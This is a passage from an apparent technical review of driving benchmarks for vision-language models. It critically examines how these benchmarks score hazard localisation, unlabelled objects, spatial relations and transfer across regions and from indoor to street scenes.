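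Other scores need correcting. After training, accuracy was still exactly 0% on three types of question that ask for full boxes or for the coordinates of lanes and crosswalks. A model that finds the centre of a box more than half the time should get some boxes right, so the scoring of these 908 questions may be faulty. Excluding them raises the trained Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on numerical geometry questions from the published 37.1% to 80%.

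Conversely, some scores before training are too high. Qwen3-VL-8B got 99.6% on predicting conflicts with other road users and 97.6% on whether paths would cross, although it could hardly locate anything. The answer to these questions is probably almost always "no". They raise its score on multiple-choice motion questions to 71.8%, but it scored only 36% on the remaining motion questions. The crossing questions matter most for spotting a hazard, so a useful test would need many more cases where the answer is "yes".

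Predicting paths remained very hard. Training cut Qwen3-VL-8B's average error from 139 to 20 metres. Qwen3.5-9B did best, with an average error of 16 metres, but only one of its 422 paths was accurate to within 1 metre, and only 18.5% were accurate to within 5 metres.

#### Location in other tests

*AUTOPILOT VQA* (Damodharan, Alshami and colleagues, July 2026) also tests location, with a sub-question about where an impact occurred. The other 27 sub-questions cover the weather, the road, who was involved and how the incident could have been prevented. Damodharan and colleagues collected more than 600 dashcam clips and ran a public competition. The best team averaged 65.8%, but the paper gives no separate score for any question. If all 28 count equally, a system could get every impact location wrong and lose only 3.6 points. Damodharan and colleagues suggest that tasks like locating the impact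 caused most of the errors, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the published scores.

*AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a better measure. In Waymo's recordings of unusual situations, people with driving experience marked the objects that mattered most to the driver, up to five per frame. The scoring compares the model's point with the object's outline and adjusts for the object's size, so it can test whether a model has found the hazard without requiring it to point to the exact centre.

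### Choosing an action

In nuReasoning, the correct decision is the one the car made. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted these labels after seeing the car's future path, and experts agreed with 84.7% of the drafts. When Gemini took the test without that path, it picked the recorded decision 44.4% of the time. The labeling task and the test have different formats, but seeing the future path evidently helps a lot. Several actions may also be acceptable in the same situation, so an answer that differs from the recorded decision isn't always wrong.

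The counterfactual questions avoid some of this problem by asking about the risk of a given action. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 37.7%, barely better than the 33% or so expected from guessing among three labels. Yet Gemini also drafted these labels, and experts agreed with 76.1% of them before making corrections. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "suboptimal" and "unsafe" is partly a matter of policy. Learning where the annotators drew that boundary probably explains much of the jump to 86.5% after training.

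Spatial training seems to help planning. Huang and colleagues trained versions of a driving model that differed only in the extra annotations they learned from. Adding spatial annotations alone cut the average error of the planned path from 1.94 to 1.60 metres.

ExceptionDrive (September 2026) doesn't need a recorded answer. Luo and colleagues mark the area that the hazard occupies, or that the car must keep out of, and measure two things:

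- **Unsafe rate:** the share of planned paths that enter the area.
- **Clearance compliance:** a path scores 0 if it enters the area and otherwise min(*d*/*d*_safe, 1), where *d* is its smallest distance from the area and *d*_safe is the required distance. If the required distance is 1 metre, a path that passes 60 centimetres away scores 0.6.

All seven planners did badly, with unsafe rates of 78.1% to 92.1%. The best was ST-P3, a 2022 planner without a language model. It kept 21.9% of its paths out of the hazard area, and nearly all of those left enough room, giving it a clearance compliance of 21.0%. AutoVLA, which uses a VLM, kept 18.1% of its paths out of the area, but its clearance compliance was only 10.4% because it often passed too close.

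These failures could occur because a planner does not notice the hazard, misjudges its distance, or notices it but reacts too little. The planned paths moved by 1.3 to 2.2 metres on average after the edit, so the planners did respond to something. The hazard areas are also uncertain. Edited objects have no lidar returns, so Luo and colleagues estimated their positions with a camera-based detector and then checked the results. A planner that placed an object slightly farther away than the detector did could stop in time by its own estimate and still count as unsafe.

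The team also asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose one of five strategies, such as slowing down or yielding. It chose an acceptable strategy in 51.9% of cases and one that was not cautious enough in 45.5%. The same model was nearly always cautious in ObsDriveBench, where the questions were explicitly about poor visibility, so its caution seems to depend heavily on how the question describes the danger. Adding a written reminder from another VLM raised the score in ExceptionDrive to 70.7%, but the reminder included a recommended strategy, which the model may have copied.

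*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) compares planners on unusual real scenes from the KITScenes LongTail dataset and concludes that models that reason in words generalise better. Alpamayo 1.5 supports this, with an average path error of 3.3 compared with 10.9 for UniAD, a conventional planner. But AutoVLA also reasons in words, and its error of 22.1 was the largest of the six models.

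### Is rarity the cause?

To show that rarity causes an error, a study has to compare rare events with similar ordinary scenes. Few of these studies do.

| Benchmark | Naming | Locating | Choosing an action | Ordinary scenes for comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CODA-LM | Scored | Box given for marked objects | Scored as advice | None |
| nuReasoning | Not scored separately | Scored | Scored | None |
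| DashBench | Scored | Not scored | Not scored | None |
| ExceptionDrive | Not scored | Not scored | Scored | Originals, used only to measure how far paths moved |
| AUTOPILOT-VQA | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score | About 27% of clips, with no separate scores |
| VLM-AutoDrive | Scored | Not scored | Not scored | Normal clips from the same videos |

Indirect evidence suggests that models' difficulty locating hazards reflects a general spatial weakness. Models without special training also judged distances badly in the ordinary traffic of NuScenes-SpatialQA. However, those models were older and mostly smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two results are not a controlled comparison.

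Some better evidence comes from within nuReasoning. After training, Qwen3.5-4B placed 46.6% of objects correctly in work zones and 46.0% in all other events, although work zones were by far the most common type in the training data. Huang and colleagues then removed work-zone clips until they made up 20% of that data. The share of objects placed correctly outside work zones fell to 33.0%, even though the model still trained on every clip of those other events. The model had evidently learned from work zones how to locate objects in general. But every scene in the comparison was unusual in some way, so the results cannot show how the model would do in routine traffic.

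Rarity may matter more for naming events than for locating them. Cosmos-Reason1 labelled crashes as normal driving even though the same test included normal clips from the same videos, and fine-tuning with extra copies of the crash clips helped greatly. But collisions are often visible for less than half a second, so the model may have missed them because they are brief rather than because they are rare.

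Existing data would allow a much better test of location. ExceptionDrive has 3,181 pairs of pictures that are meant to differ only in the hazard. Researchers could ask a model for the distance to the same unedited van in both pictures and check its answers against the van's original nuScenes box. Any consistent drop in accuracy would come from the hazard or from flaws in the editing. Researchers could also check how often each planner's original path crossed the area where the hazard later appears. Without that figure, it is hard to tell whether a planner with an unsafe rate of 78% ignored most hazards or avoided many of them.

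### How few examples there are

DashBench's overall scores are fairly precise. With 1,709 clips, GPT-5's 46.5% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. But 37 of the 88 categories have fewer than 10 clips, so their scores are close to meaningless. Qwen3-VL-8B's 86.7% on flooded roads comes from only three clips, and a model that succeeds half the time would get all three right one time in eight.

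Qwen3-VL-8B never identified dangerous overtaking in 17 clips, but this result is uncertain because a model with a true success rate of 16% would fail on all 17 about one time in twenty. Using five prompts per clip doesn't remove the uncertainty, because the answers all concern the same events. The failure on future paths in nuReasoning is much more certain, because a model with a true success rate above about 0.7% would be unlikely to miss all 422 questions.

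The most dangerous events are the scarcest. Clips rated 9 or 10 make up 0.4% of nuReasoning, so its test set of 1,000 clips would contain about four at that rate. VLM-AutoDrive tests on 66 collisions, so a success rate of around 70% has a standard error of nearly 6 points. In ExceptionDrive, only about 115 pairs involve traffic signals and rules. Its full set of 3,181 pairs comes from at most 850 original scenes, so many pairs must share a scene, and the results are less certain than they would be if every pair came from a different one.

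Adding common events to a benchmark makes the overall score more precise but does little to measure performance on rare ones. The 37 smallest categories in DashBench together contain 142 clips, about 8% of the total, so a model could fail on all of them and lose at most 8 points.

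## Can models reason about objects and relations that the datasets do not label?

No published driving test seems to measure this directly. In tests of detecting unlabelled objects, the best systems found and correctly named about one in six. In other tests, systems matched free-form descriptions to labelled objects much better when they wrote a small geometry program than when they compared pictures with text. Researchers know little about how well models relate an unusual object to the traffic around it.

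### Two fixed lists

A standard benchmark depends on a list of object categories and a list of relations. For "the car left of the truck", a program can compare the positions of the boxes that annotators drew around both vehicles. But in "the mattress sliding off the trailer ahead", the mattress has no box because it is not one of the 23 nuScenes categories, and "sliding off" is not among the templates that Tian and colleagues used. A box might show that the mattress overhangs the trailer, but detecting whether it is moving would take several frames and quite precise boxes.

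Newer driving work has similar limits. *GraphPilot* (2025) gives a driving model a structured list of the objects in a scene and their relations, but the only relations it includes between road users are nearness, direction and sideways position. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) includes a task in which a model must locate an object from a description, but the answers come from annotated boxes, so the target is always a labelled object.

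A model or test is open-vocabulary if it is not limited to a fixed list of object names or relations. Any VLM is open-vocabulary in this weak sense because it can discuss objects such as mattresses, but it may still get a mattress's position wrong.

### A test with four cells

The cleanest test would vary the objects and the relations separately:

| | Known relation | New relation |
| --- | --- | --- |
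| **Known object** | The car is left of the truck | The car is wedged between the truck and the kerb |
| **New object** | The mattress is left of the truck | The mattress is sliding off the trailer |

If accuracy drops only for new objects, the model probably can't find or recognise them. Drawing a box around the mattress and asking again would help confirm this, since the drop should then mostly disappear. A drop only for new relations suggests that the model can't interpret the phrase or can't detect the relation in the picture. The last cell, where both are new, shows whether the combination adds further difficulty. Suppose a model scores 90% with a known object and relation, 80% with a new object and 75% with a new relation. If the losses add up, it should score about 65% when both are new. A score of 50% would mean that the model handles a new object or a new relation tolerably, but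 not both together.

The comparison only works if the cells are otherwise equally hard. A mattress is smaller than a truck, and "wedged between" involves three objects instead of two, so the scenes should match in distance, visibility and object size. "New" here means new to the benchmark's labels, not necessarily to the model.

#### The same idea on ordinary photographs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Modeling*, came close to this design, though not for driving. They used a set of everyday photographs with 150 object categories and 50 relation types. Their model, OvSGTR, finds the objects in a picture and lists relations such as "man riding horse". They withheld 30% of the object categories from training, then 15 of the relation types, then both. The scores below are for their largest model and give the share of labelled relations that appeared among its 50 most confident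 answers:

| Withheld from training | All relations | Involving new objects | New relation types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 37.6% | | |
| Object categories | 21.2% | 15.8% | |
| Relation types | 27.9% | | 22.9% |
| Both | 17.8% | 15.7% | 17.2% |

Even here one cell is missing, because there is no separate score for cases where the object and the relation are both new.

In one variant, the model received the true objects and their locations. It recovered 60.8% of the relations involving new objects, almost the same as its 60.9% over all relations. So new objects hurt performance because the model had trouble finding them, not because their relations were harder to identify.

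There are two reasons for caution. First, the model had probably seen many of the "new" relations, which included some as ordinary as "on", when it was pre-trained on 644,000 pictures that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had annotated with relations. Without any such pre-training, OvSGTR recovered none of the withheld relation types. Second, a relation can often be guessed from the object categories alone. *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026) found that a frequency table, which lists the usual relations for each pair of object categories and uses no pixels, beat a trained model on the standard measure for this task. For a man and a horse, "riding" is a good guess without the image. A driving version would need the same check, because "on" is even easier to guess for a car and a road.

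### Finding objects outside the list

*OpenAD* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the main driving benchmark for unlabelled objects. It has 2,000 scenes from nuScenes and four other driving datasets, and each scene contains at least one unusual object that the original annotators had not labelled. A VLM picked out candidate scenes and people filtered them. The team then added three-dimensional boxes for 6,597 unusual objects to the existing boxes for 13,164 common ones. The objects cover 206 categories, including open manhole covers, cement blocks, tangled wires and bicycles hanging from the backs of cars.

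A detection counts if it is close enough to the object and has a suitable name. For position, the team averages over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. For the name, they compare the system's wording with the label using CLIP, the model that turns text into vectors, and in the results below they require a similarity of at least 0.9. These are the shares of objects found in the scenes from nuScenes, for systems trained on nuScenes:

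| System | Sensors | Familiar categories | New categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BEVFormer v2 | Cameras | 56.6% | 0.0% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| Find n' Propagate | Lidar | 18.5% | 10.8% |
| OpenAD-Y | Cameras | 14.6% | 7.2% |
| OpenAD-Y | Cameras and lidar | 30.0% | 12.7% |
| OpenAD-G with BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 64.8% | 10.6% |

The first two are conventional detectors, the last is a combination, and the rest are open-vocabulary. On scenes from the other four datasets, the best result for new categories was 17.0%.

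The zeros do not show that conventional detectors failed to locate the objects. These detectors can only output the category names they were trained on, so one would score zero even if it drew a perfect box around every manhole cover but labeled each one a traffic cone. The open-vocabulary scores may also be too low. Some of these systems need a list of names to search for, and Xia and colleagues supplied the common categories of the five datasets plus "object that affects traffic" and "others". A system that located tangled wires and reported an "object that affects traffic" would probably fail the similarity test.

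Models find it much easier to name an object that has already been located. While building the benchmark, the team gave a VLM images with a box drawn around each object, and it named about 90% of them correctly, though open manholes and fallen wires remained difficult. The two results come from different systems with different scoring, and people corrected labels that a VLM had drafted, which may have inflated the 90% figure. Still, like the experiment on ordinary photographs, they suggest that finding the object is the main obstacle.

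OpenAD contains no questions about relations, but a program could generate them from its bounding boxes in the usual way, such as "Is the cement block to the left of the bus?" If the objects were spread evenly, each scene would have about 3.3 unusual and 6.6 common objects. Pairing each unusual object with each common one in the same scene would give roughly 43,000 pairs across the dataset. Removing hidden and tiny objects would considerably reduce that number, but plenty should remain to test known relations on new objects. Nobody seems to have published such a set.

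### Semantic-Drive: the wheelchair and the dumpster

Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Semantic-Drive*, built a system that searches driving recordings for unusual hazards. It runs on a single consumer graphics card and works in three steps:

1. An open-vocabulary detector looks for a custom list of things, such as orange drums and debris. It keeps even doubtful detections, down to a confidence of 15%.
2. Several VLMs each examine the front three camera pictures together with the detector's list. Their instructions tell them to treat low-confidence detections as guesses to verify.
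3. A language model combines their reports, and a fixed set of rules penalises objects that neither the detector nor the VLMs reported.

Guillen-Perez ran it on 2,550 moments from 850 nuScenes scenes and highlights two finds, a wheelchair user in an active lane and a dumpster blocking the road. These are single examples, so they don't show how often it succeeds. nuScenes labels wheelchairs, but its official detection task leaves them out, so a detector trained for that task would never report one.

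The measured results come from 108 difficult frames that a person had checked. The score depends on whether the system attached the right tags to a frame, such as "construction" or "debris":

| Method | Share of true tags found | Share of reported tags correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 47.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B alone | 81.4% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B with the detector's list | 93.2% | 71.4% |
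| Full system | 96.6% | 71.2% |

The detector's list clearly helped the VLM notice small things, such as distant cones, which again suggests that finding objects is a bottleneck. But the headline claim that the full system found 96.6% of tags is doubtful. In the breakdown by category, it found 97% of weather tags, 95% of construction tags and between 75% and 92% of the rest. The overall figure could only be that high if at least four fifths of the true tags concerned weather, but then about 90% of the reported tags should be correct, not 71.2%. Either the overall scores include other categories or one of the tables is wrong. The 75% for debris, the lowest of the five categories, is more relevant to unlabelled objects.

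These results don't measure spatial reasoning, because a frame with the right tag counts as a success even if the system puts the object in the wrong place. The system also judges distance crudely, mainly by marking an object as close if its bounding box fills more than a tenth of the image, whatever the object's real size. In the dumpster scene, it identified the obstruction but initially rated the risk at only 3 out of 10, although the dumpster blocked the whole lane.

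In the wheelchair example, the VLM's written reasoning correctly described a wheelchair user, but the output format's fixed list had no such option, so the final record was "cyclist in lane". A benchmark with fixed answer options could hide a model's open-vocabulary ability in the same way.

### Free-form descriptions of labelled objects

Grounding tests, in which a system must find whatever a phrase describes, allow much richer language than templates. Talk2Car has 11,959 human-written expressions about front-camera images from nuScenes. *Think Before You Drive* (2025) describes the Macau dataset MoCAD as having more than 13,000 images, with commands that average 12.5 words. *NuGrounding* (2025) extends the task to all six nuScenes cameras. In its examples, earlier systems failed even on known objects and relations. One missed a silver car behind a red one, and another missed a black car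 in front of it.

In *LLM-RG*, Saxena, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tested a system on Talk2Car without training it for the task. A VLM describes each candidate object, and a language model then reasons over the descriptions and positions in text. Adding 3D positions improved the results. This is consistent with distance being hard to judge from a flat image, but the added positions also mean that the system no longer has to work out all of the geometry from the image.

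These tests generally don't separate phrases with familiar relations from phrases with unfamiliar ones. A model can also resolve many phrases without using the relation. If the street has only one black car, a model can find "the black car on the right" without understanding "right".

#### RefAV

*RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) measured how much the relation matters. Its benchmark has 10,000 descriptions for 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with 30 labelled categories. One example is a vehicle turning left through the ego vehicle's path in the rain. A system has to find which objects fit the description and when. Some descriptions fit nothing in the recording.

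The team wrote 28 small functions for things like turning, being near another object or having something in front. A language model combined these functions into programs and described each program in words, and people checked the results. For interactions that the functions could not express, people watched the validation and test videos and wrote the descriptions themselves.

The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines finding the right objects with following them over time. The team ran each method once with the true paths of all objects and once with the paths that an automatic tracker produced:

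| Method | True paths | Tracker's paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every object of the named category | 21.4 | 19.2 |
| Compare pictures of each object with the description, using CLIP | 24.6 | 17.2 |
| Have a language model write a program from the functions | 64.8 | 50.1 |

The first method ignores the relation, so it returns all cars for the description "car turning left". With realistic tracking, it still beat CLIP, which compares pictures with text. The programs did far better, but even with perfect object positions they fell 35 points short of a perfect score, and tracking errors lowered the score by another 15 points. When the objects are ordinary and the descriptions complicated, most of the loss comes from relating the objects rather than finding them, which is the opposite of the pattern for unlabelled objects.

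The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because the same kind of functions produced most of the correct answers. Davidson and colleagues report that programs fail when no suitable function exists, as with weather. The hand-written descriptions are the closest driving equivalent to a test of known objects with new relations, but the main results include no separate score for them.

*AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an entry in the 2026 competition on this benchmark, extends the function list with functions that pass a question to a VLM, Qwen3.5-27B, when it can't be answered from the boxes. These functions cover unusual object types, hidden objects and attached cargo, so "mattress on a trailer" could at least be expressed. Together with more robust geometric functions, they raised the validation score from 24.0 to 31.5, the largest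 gain from any single change, but the VLM's separate contribution is unclear.

Their entry scored 36.4 on the test set and the winner scored 38.5, according to the leaderboard in Deng, Xue and colleagues (2026), *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge*. The original program-writing method scored 26.3 on that leaderboard, about half its published 50.1, so the test or the scoring must have changed, and scores from the two years are not comparable.

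#### Which cells the tests fill

| Test | Known object, known relation | New object, known relation | Known object, new relation | Both new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NuScenes-SpatialQA | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenAD | No relations | Boxes exist, but no questions | No | No |
| Semantic-Drive | No relations | Objects only | No | No |
| Talk2Car | Yes | No | Some, without a separate score | No |
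| RefAV | Yes | No | Some, without a separate score | No |

The last of the four columns is empty for every driving benchmark. The strongest models of late 2026 seem to have no published results on the visual part of any of these tests.

### How to score an answer without a fixed list

If a model shown the mattress writes "a bed is coming loose from the trailer", a person would accept the answer, but exact matching against the label would mark it wrong. There are three main ways to score such answers, and each works for a different part of the problem.

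Geometric rules take little compute and give consistent results, but they can usually only rule a relation out, not confirm it. For example, a mattress 6 metres from a trailer is not sliding off it, but a mattress touching the trailer could be sliding, resting or strapped down. Neau applied this idea to 4.3 million relations, expressed in 10,102 different phrases, that a VLM had written for general photographs. A program removed the relations that the bounding boxes contradicted and recorded how many it could not check.

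Human labels can resolve cases that the geometry leaves ambiguous, provided several people judge each case independently and are allowed to answer "can't tell". If people agree with each other about "blocking" only 80% of the time, a model that agrees with them 80% of the time is doing as well as anyone could expect.

**A model used as a grader** handles differences in wording well, but it needs the object positions. DriveBench's grader gave the same answer a much lower score when it also had the question and a description of the object. Without the object positions, a grader could easily pass a fluent answer that puts the mattress on the wrong side.

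The sensible approach is to combine rules that remove impossible answers, a grader that assesses the wording, and people who check a sample of the grader's decisions.

#### Synonyms and near-synonyms

OpenAD compares words by their vectors, which is reasonable for objects because "bin" and "dustbin" should have similar vectors. The same method would fail for relations. Neau found that CLIP-style text encoders give "above" and "below" a similarity of 0.95, presumably because the two words appear in similar sentences. Even at OpenAD's strictest threshold of 0.9, "above" would count as correct when the true answer is "below". Neau had to retrain a text encoder to make the vectors of such opposites less similar.

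Words that look interchangeable can differ in meaning in traffic. Cao and colleagues did not let their system swap "passing" with "overtaking", "stopped" with "parked" or "near" with "next to". Correct answers can also be missing from the annotations. A person riding a bicycle is also sitting on it, but a model that answers "sitting on" is marked wrong if the annotator wrote only "riding".

Testing specific statements avoids much of this. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) used pictures of simple shapes and included two kinds of wrong answer for each true one. For "cube left of sphere", these are "cube right of sphere", which reverses the relation, and "sphere left of cube", which swaps the objects. A model that recognises only the objects can't tell either from the true answer. The driving equivalent would pair "the car is blocking the bus" with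 "the bus is blocking the car". This check is important because language models often get the direction wrong, as Davidson and colleagues and Deng and colleagues found when reviewing programs.

#### Whose left?

If an oncoming truck faces the ego vehicle, a cyclist on the truck's own left appears to the right of the truck in the camera image. "The cyclist is left of the truck" is therefore true from the truck's viewpoint and false from the camera's. In robotics, left and right can also be defined by fixed axes in the room, as in *EmbodimentSemantic* (2026). All three conventions are valid, so a correct answer can be marked wrong if the question doesn't specify which one to use. General tests offer little practice with these differences in viewpoint. *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Understand Spatial Relations?* (2025) reports that only 6% of VSR, an established test of spatial relations,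 uses a first-person perspective.

#### Vague relations

"Blocking" needs a definition before anyone can score it. Suppose the mattress covers 1.4 metres from one edge of a 3.5-metre lane. A car 1.9 metres wide would fit through the remaining 2.1 metres with 10 centimetres on each side. Most drivers would call the lane blocked, but comparing widths alone would classify it as clear. A rule requiring 30 centimetres on each side would match the drivers' judgement here, though perhaps not for a slow car in a car park. A good test would have a published rule and leave out borderline cases or score them separately.

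"About to merge" is harder to label because it concerns the future. A program could look ahead in the recording and answer "yes" if the car enters the next lane within 3 seconds. But a driver may signal, drift towards the line and then change their mind. The correct answer would then be recorded as "no", although "yes" was the best reading of the picture. Human judgments made from the same frames the model is given are fairer. The later recording is still useful for checking whether those judgments tend to be right.

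### RelateSeg: adding rules about position

One proposed remedy is to build spatial logic into the model. Lin, Huang and Gong (2025) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Spatial Reasoning in Segmentation* with RelateSeg, which labels every pixel of a picture with an object name from an open list. They built it for general photographs and did not test it on road scenes.

RelateSeg starts by having a VLM list the objects and judge, for each pair, whether one is left or right of the other and above or below it. It checks each judgment with a yes-or-no question and resolves contradictions. It then turns the results into rules. If the cat is to the right of the person, every cat pixel should lie to the right of the person's average position. For each pixel, the penalty for breaking the rule is

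−log(1 − *p*(1 − *r*))

where *p* is the probability that the pixel is part of the cat, and *r* is 1 if the pixel lies in the permitted area and 0 if it doesn't. A pixel that is 90% "cat" on the wrong side costs 2.3, and the same pixel on the right side costs nothing. The system adjusts its labels for each picture over 15 steps to lower the total penalty.

The gains are small. Under the same settings, the rules raised the main score, the average overlap between predicted and true areas, from 62.8% to 63.1% on one set of photographs and from 35.0% to 35.3% on another. In pictures with four object categories, the gains were 3.0 and 0.6 points. With more than four, results became erratic.

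The method has several problems for driving. Its rules apply to whole categories, so "the car is left of the bus" fails when there are cars on both sides of the bus. Lin and colleagues list scenes with several objects of the same kind among the method's failures. It covers only four relations, all in the image plane, so it cannot represent nearer or farther. The rules also depend on the accuracy of the VLM that supplies them, and several VLMs scored close to chance on left and right in nuScenes. Processing one image takes about 36 seconds.

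RelateSeg also uses relations to improve object labels, whereas a driving model needs to get the relations themselves right. RelateSeg might help separate a mattress from the trailer beneath it, but it has no rule for the relation "sliding off".

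## Does spatial skill carry over to other places and datasets, and what training helps?

In the few published tests, skill at judging spatial relations carries over to new places fairly well. Skill at estimating distances in metres carried over between countries but failed completely to carry over between rooms and streets. Training on driving questions greatly improves answers to similar questions, but the gains on unfamiliar ones are much smaller or mixed. No published study seems to have shown that any kind of training makes a VLM's spatial answers more robust to weather it wasn't trained on.

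### From China to other countries

For *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected 3,847 hours of front-camera driving video from YouTube and Bilibili, covering 63 countries and regions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other regions. In a second experiment, they trained the model only on countries that drive on the right and tested it on places that drive on the left.

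All scores run from 0 to 100. The spatial score combines each object's type with its distance and angle from the ego vehicle and other objects. The planning score includes the driving-action score, which is the share of correct choices among actions such as braking or turning left.

| Trained on → tested on | Scene description and risk | Spatial perception | Distance from ego vehicle | Driving action | Planning |
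| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed regions → mixed regions | 89.2 | 74.5 | 88.0 | 29.5 | 51.2 |
| China → Europe | 87.4 | 73.9 | 91.5 | 12.7 | 57.6 |
| China → Japan and Korea | 86.0 | 73.7 | 89.4 | 12.8 | 57.4 |
| China → United States | 87.3 | 74.6 | 90.3 | 11.7 | 59.7 |
| China → other countries | 85.4 | 75.8 | 92.4 | 12.7 | 63.4 |
| Right-hand → left-hand traffic | 89.2 | 75.1 | 85.2 | 11.0 | 58.5 |

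The published results do not include the China-trained model's score on Chinese roads, so we cannot calculate a robustness gap. The mixed-region model in the first row is the closest available comparison.

Compared with that reference, spatial perception held up well everywhere. The distance score falls linearly from 100 to 60 as the average error rises from 11% to 39%. If the team applied this rule to the average error, the mixed-region model's distance estimates were off by about 20%, the China-trained model's by 17% to 19%, and those of the model tested on left-hand traffic by 21%. GPT-5, which had no training on the benchmark, was off by about 39%.

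The distance labels make this less conclusive than it looks. Internet videos come without lidar, so software estimated every position by reconstructing the three-dimensional shape of the scene from the video frames and then setting the scale, usually from an assumed standard height for the camera above the road. If the software assumes 1.5 metres but the camera sits 2 metres up in a van, every labelled distance will be 25% too short. A model that has learned the same assumption will make the same error and be scored as correct. The test therefore partly measures how well the model reproduces the labelling software's estimates in a new country.

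Wang and colleagues checked the method on 500 samples from STRIDE-QA, and only about 3% were off by more than 8% in distance or angle. This is reassuring, but all the samples come from Tokyo. One advantage of internet video is that it comes from many dashcams, so a model trained on it cannot rely on a single focal length or camera height. This may be why the model's distance estimates transferred well.

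The steady scores for describing scenes are weaker evidence of transfer, because the reference descriptions follow a fixed template covering weather, time of day, road type and number of lanes, and the scoring leaves out relations between objects. Most clips show clear weather, so a stock description would often match. The ability to rate risk as low, medium or high transferred less well, with accuracy falling from 78.7% for the mixed-region model to between 70.1% and 75.3% for the China-trained one.

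#### Did planning get worse?

When the region changed, the action score fell sharply, but the predicted positions of the car became so much more accurate that the planning total rose in every region. Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that planning suffered most from the change, especially the choice of action. The regional test sets were probably easier for path prediction than the mixed one, which is another reason to want a China-on-China result.

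They attribute the drop in the action score to local traffic conventions. But the score in the United States, which drives on the right like mainland China, was almost as low as in the left-hand-traffic test, so the side of the road cannot be the main cause. There are three speed actions and three steering actions, so if an answer must get both right, random choice would score about 11%, close to what these models achieved.

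Noisy labels may also contribute. The label changes from "constant speed" to "accelerating" at only 0.15 metres per second squared. With frames half a second apart, an error of 4 centimetres in one estimated position could change the label.

### From rooms to streets

*SpatialMosaic* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B on questions about only indoor scenes, then tested it on street scenes from Waymo's recordings. Each question comes with two to five pictures that overlap little, and at least one of them does not show the object the question is about.

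| Score | Rooms: before | Rooms: after | Streets: before | Streets: after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relation between objects | 52.3 | 77.1 | 53.5 | 65.3 |
| Choosing the best view | 41.0 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 67.2 |
| Location, multiple choice | 37.3 | 61.0 | 37.5 | 58.0 |
| Distance from camera to object | 11.7 | 38.3 | 27.6 | 7.7 |
| Distance between objects | 12.5 | 38.8 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

About half of the gain on relations from indoor training carried over to the street, as did most of the gain on the other two multiple-choice tasks. For distance from the camera, indoor training more than tripled the score in rooms but cut it by almost three quarters on the street.

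Distance estimation probably got worse because objects on a road are often tens of metres away, while those in a room are usually within a few metres. A model that has learned to give room-sized distances might put a car 25 metres ahead at 4 metres. Lee and colleagues describe the transfer as robust, and their average score on streets rose from 46.2 to 56.9. But that average includes the drop in distance estimation, which a driving model needs to judge when to brake.

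They also tried adding VGGT, a network that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry from several pictures. This raised the camera-distance score on streets from 7.7 to 12.9, less than half of what the model scored before any training. VGGT's output has no fixed unit, so Wang and colleagues, who used it to label their videos, needed the separate camera-height step to get metres. Better geometry of this kind can improve a model's grasp of the layout without giving it the scene's scale. Most failures of depth models are similar, with the right structure but the wrong scale.

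Some of the multiple-choice gain may come from familiarity with the question templates, which are the same for indoor and outdoor scenes. Scores on the questions without the images would help separate this familiarity from spatial skill, but the main results do not include them.

### New questions about familiar pictures

A test can be zero-shot without showing the model anything visually new. For OmniDrive-R1, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on driving questions from DriveLMM-o1 and then tested it on SURDS, which they present as a test of generalisation beyond the training domain. But both question sets draw on nuScenes, so only the questions in SURDS were new to the model. Even if the two sets share no images, the cameras and cities are the same, and most nuScenes validation frames lie within a few metres of a training frame.

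The training method is interesting in its own right. While reasoning, the model can name an object, draw a box around it and receive an enlarged crop of that region. Reinforcement learning then rewards it in two ways. It gets credit for a correct and properly formatted final answer, and during a first stage on general pictures it also gets credit for each crop that matches the name it gave. CLIP measures the match, so nobody has to label the right region by hand. To discourage needless zooming, each further crop earns less than the one before:

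*R* = Σ sim_t × λ^(t−1)

Here sim_t is the similarity between crop *t* and its name, and λ is a discount factor.

| SURDS task | Random answers | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OmniDrive-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel location | 1.1% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| Which is closer | 8.8% | 11.5% | 46.3% |
| Left/right | 11.6% | 18.0% | 46.5% |
| Depth | 34.3% | 26.0% | 36.7% |
| Front/behind | 11.9% | 9.3% | 13.4% |
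| Heading | 5.7% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| Average | 12.2% | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from finding objects in the picture and comparing two objects. The depth score rose by almost 11 points but only reached chance, so the model had learned little about absolute distance. This fits the method, because CLIP can be used to check that a crop shows a van but not that the van is 20 metres away.

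Removing the reward for good crops lowered accuracy on DriveLMM-o1's own multiple-choice questions from 73.6% to 57.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on SURDS, so it is less certain that this reward caused the gain there.

### Does it matter which driving questions a model trains on?

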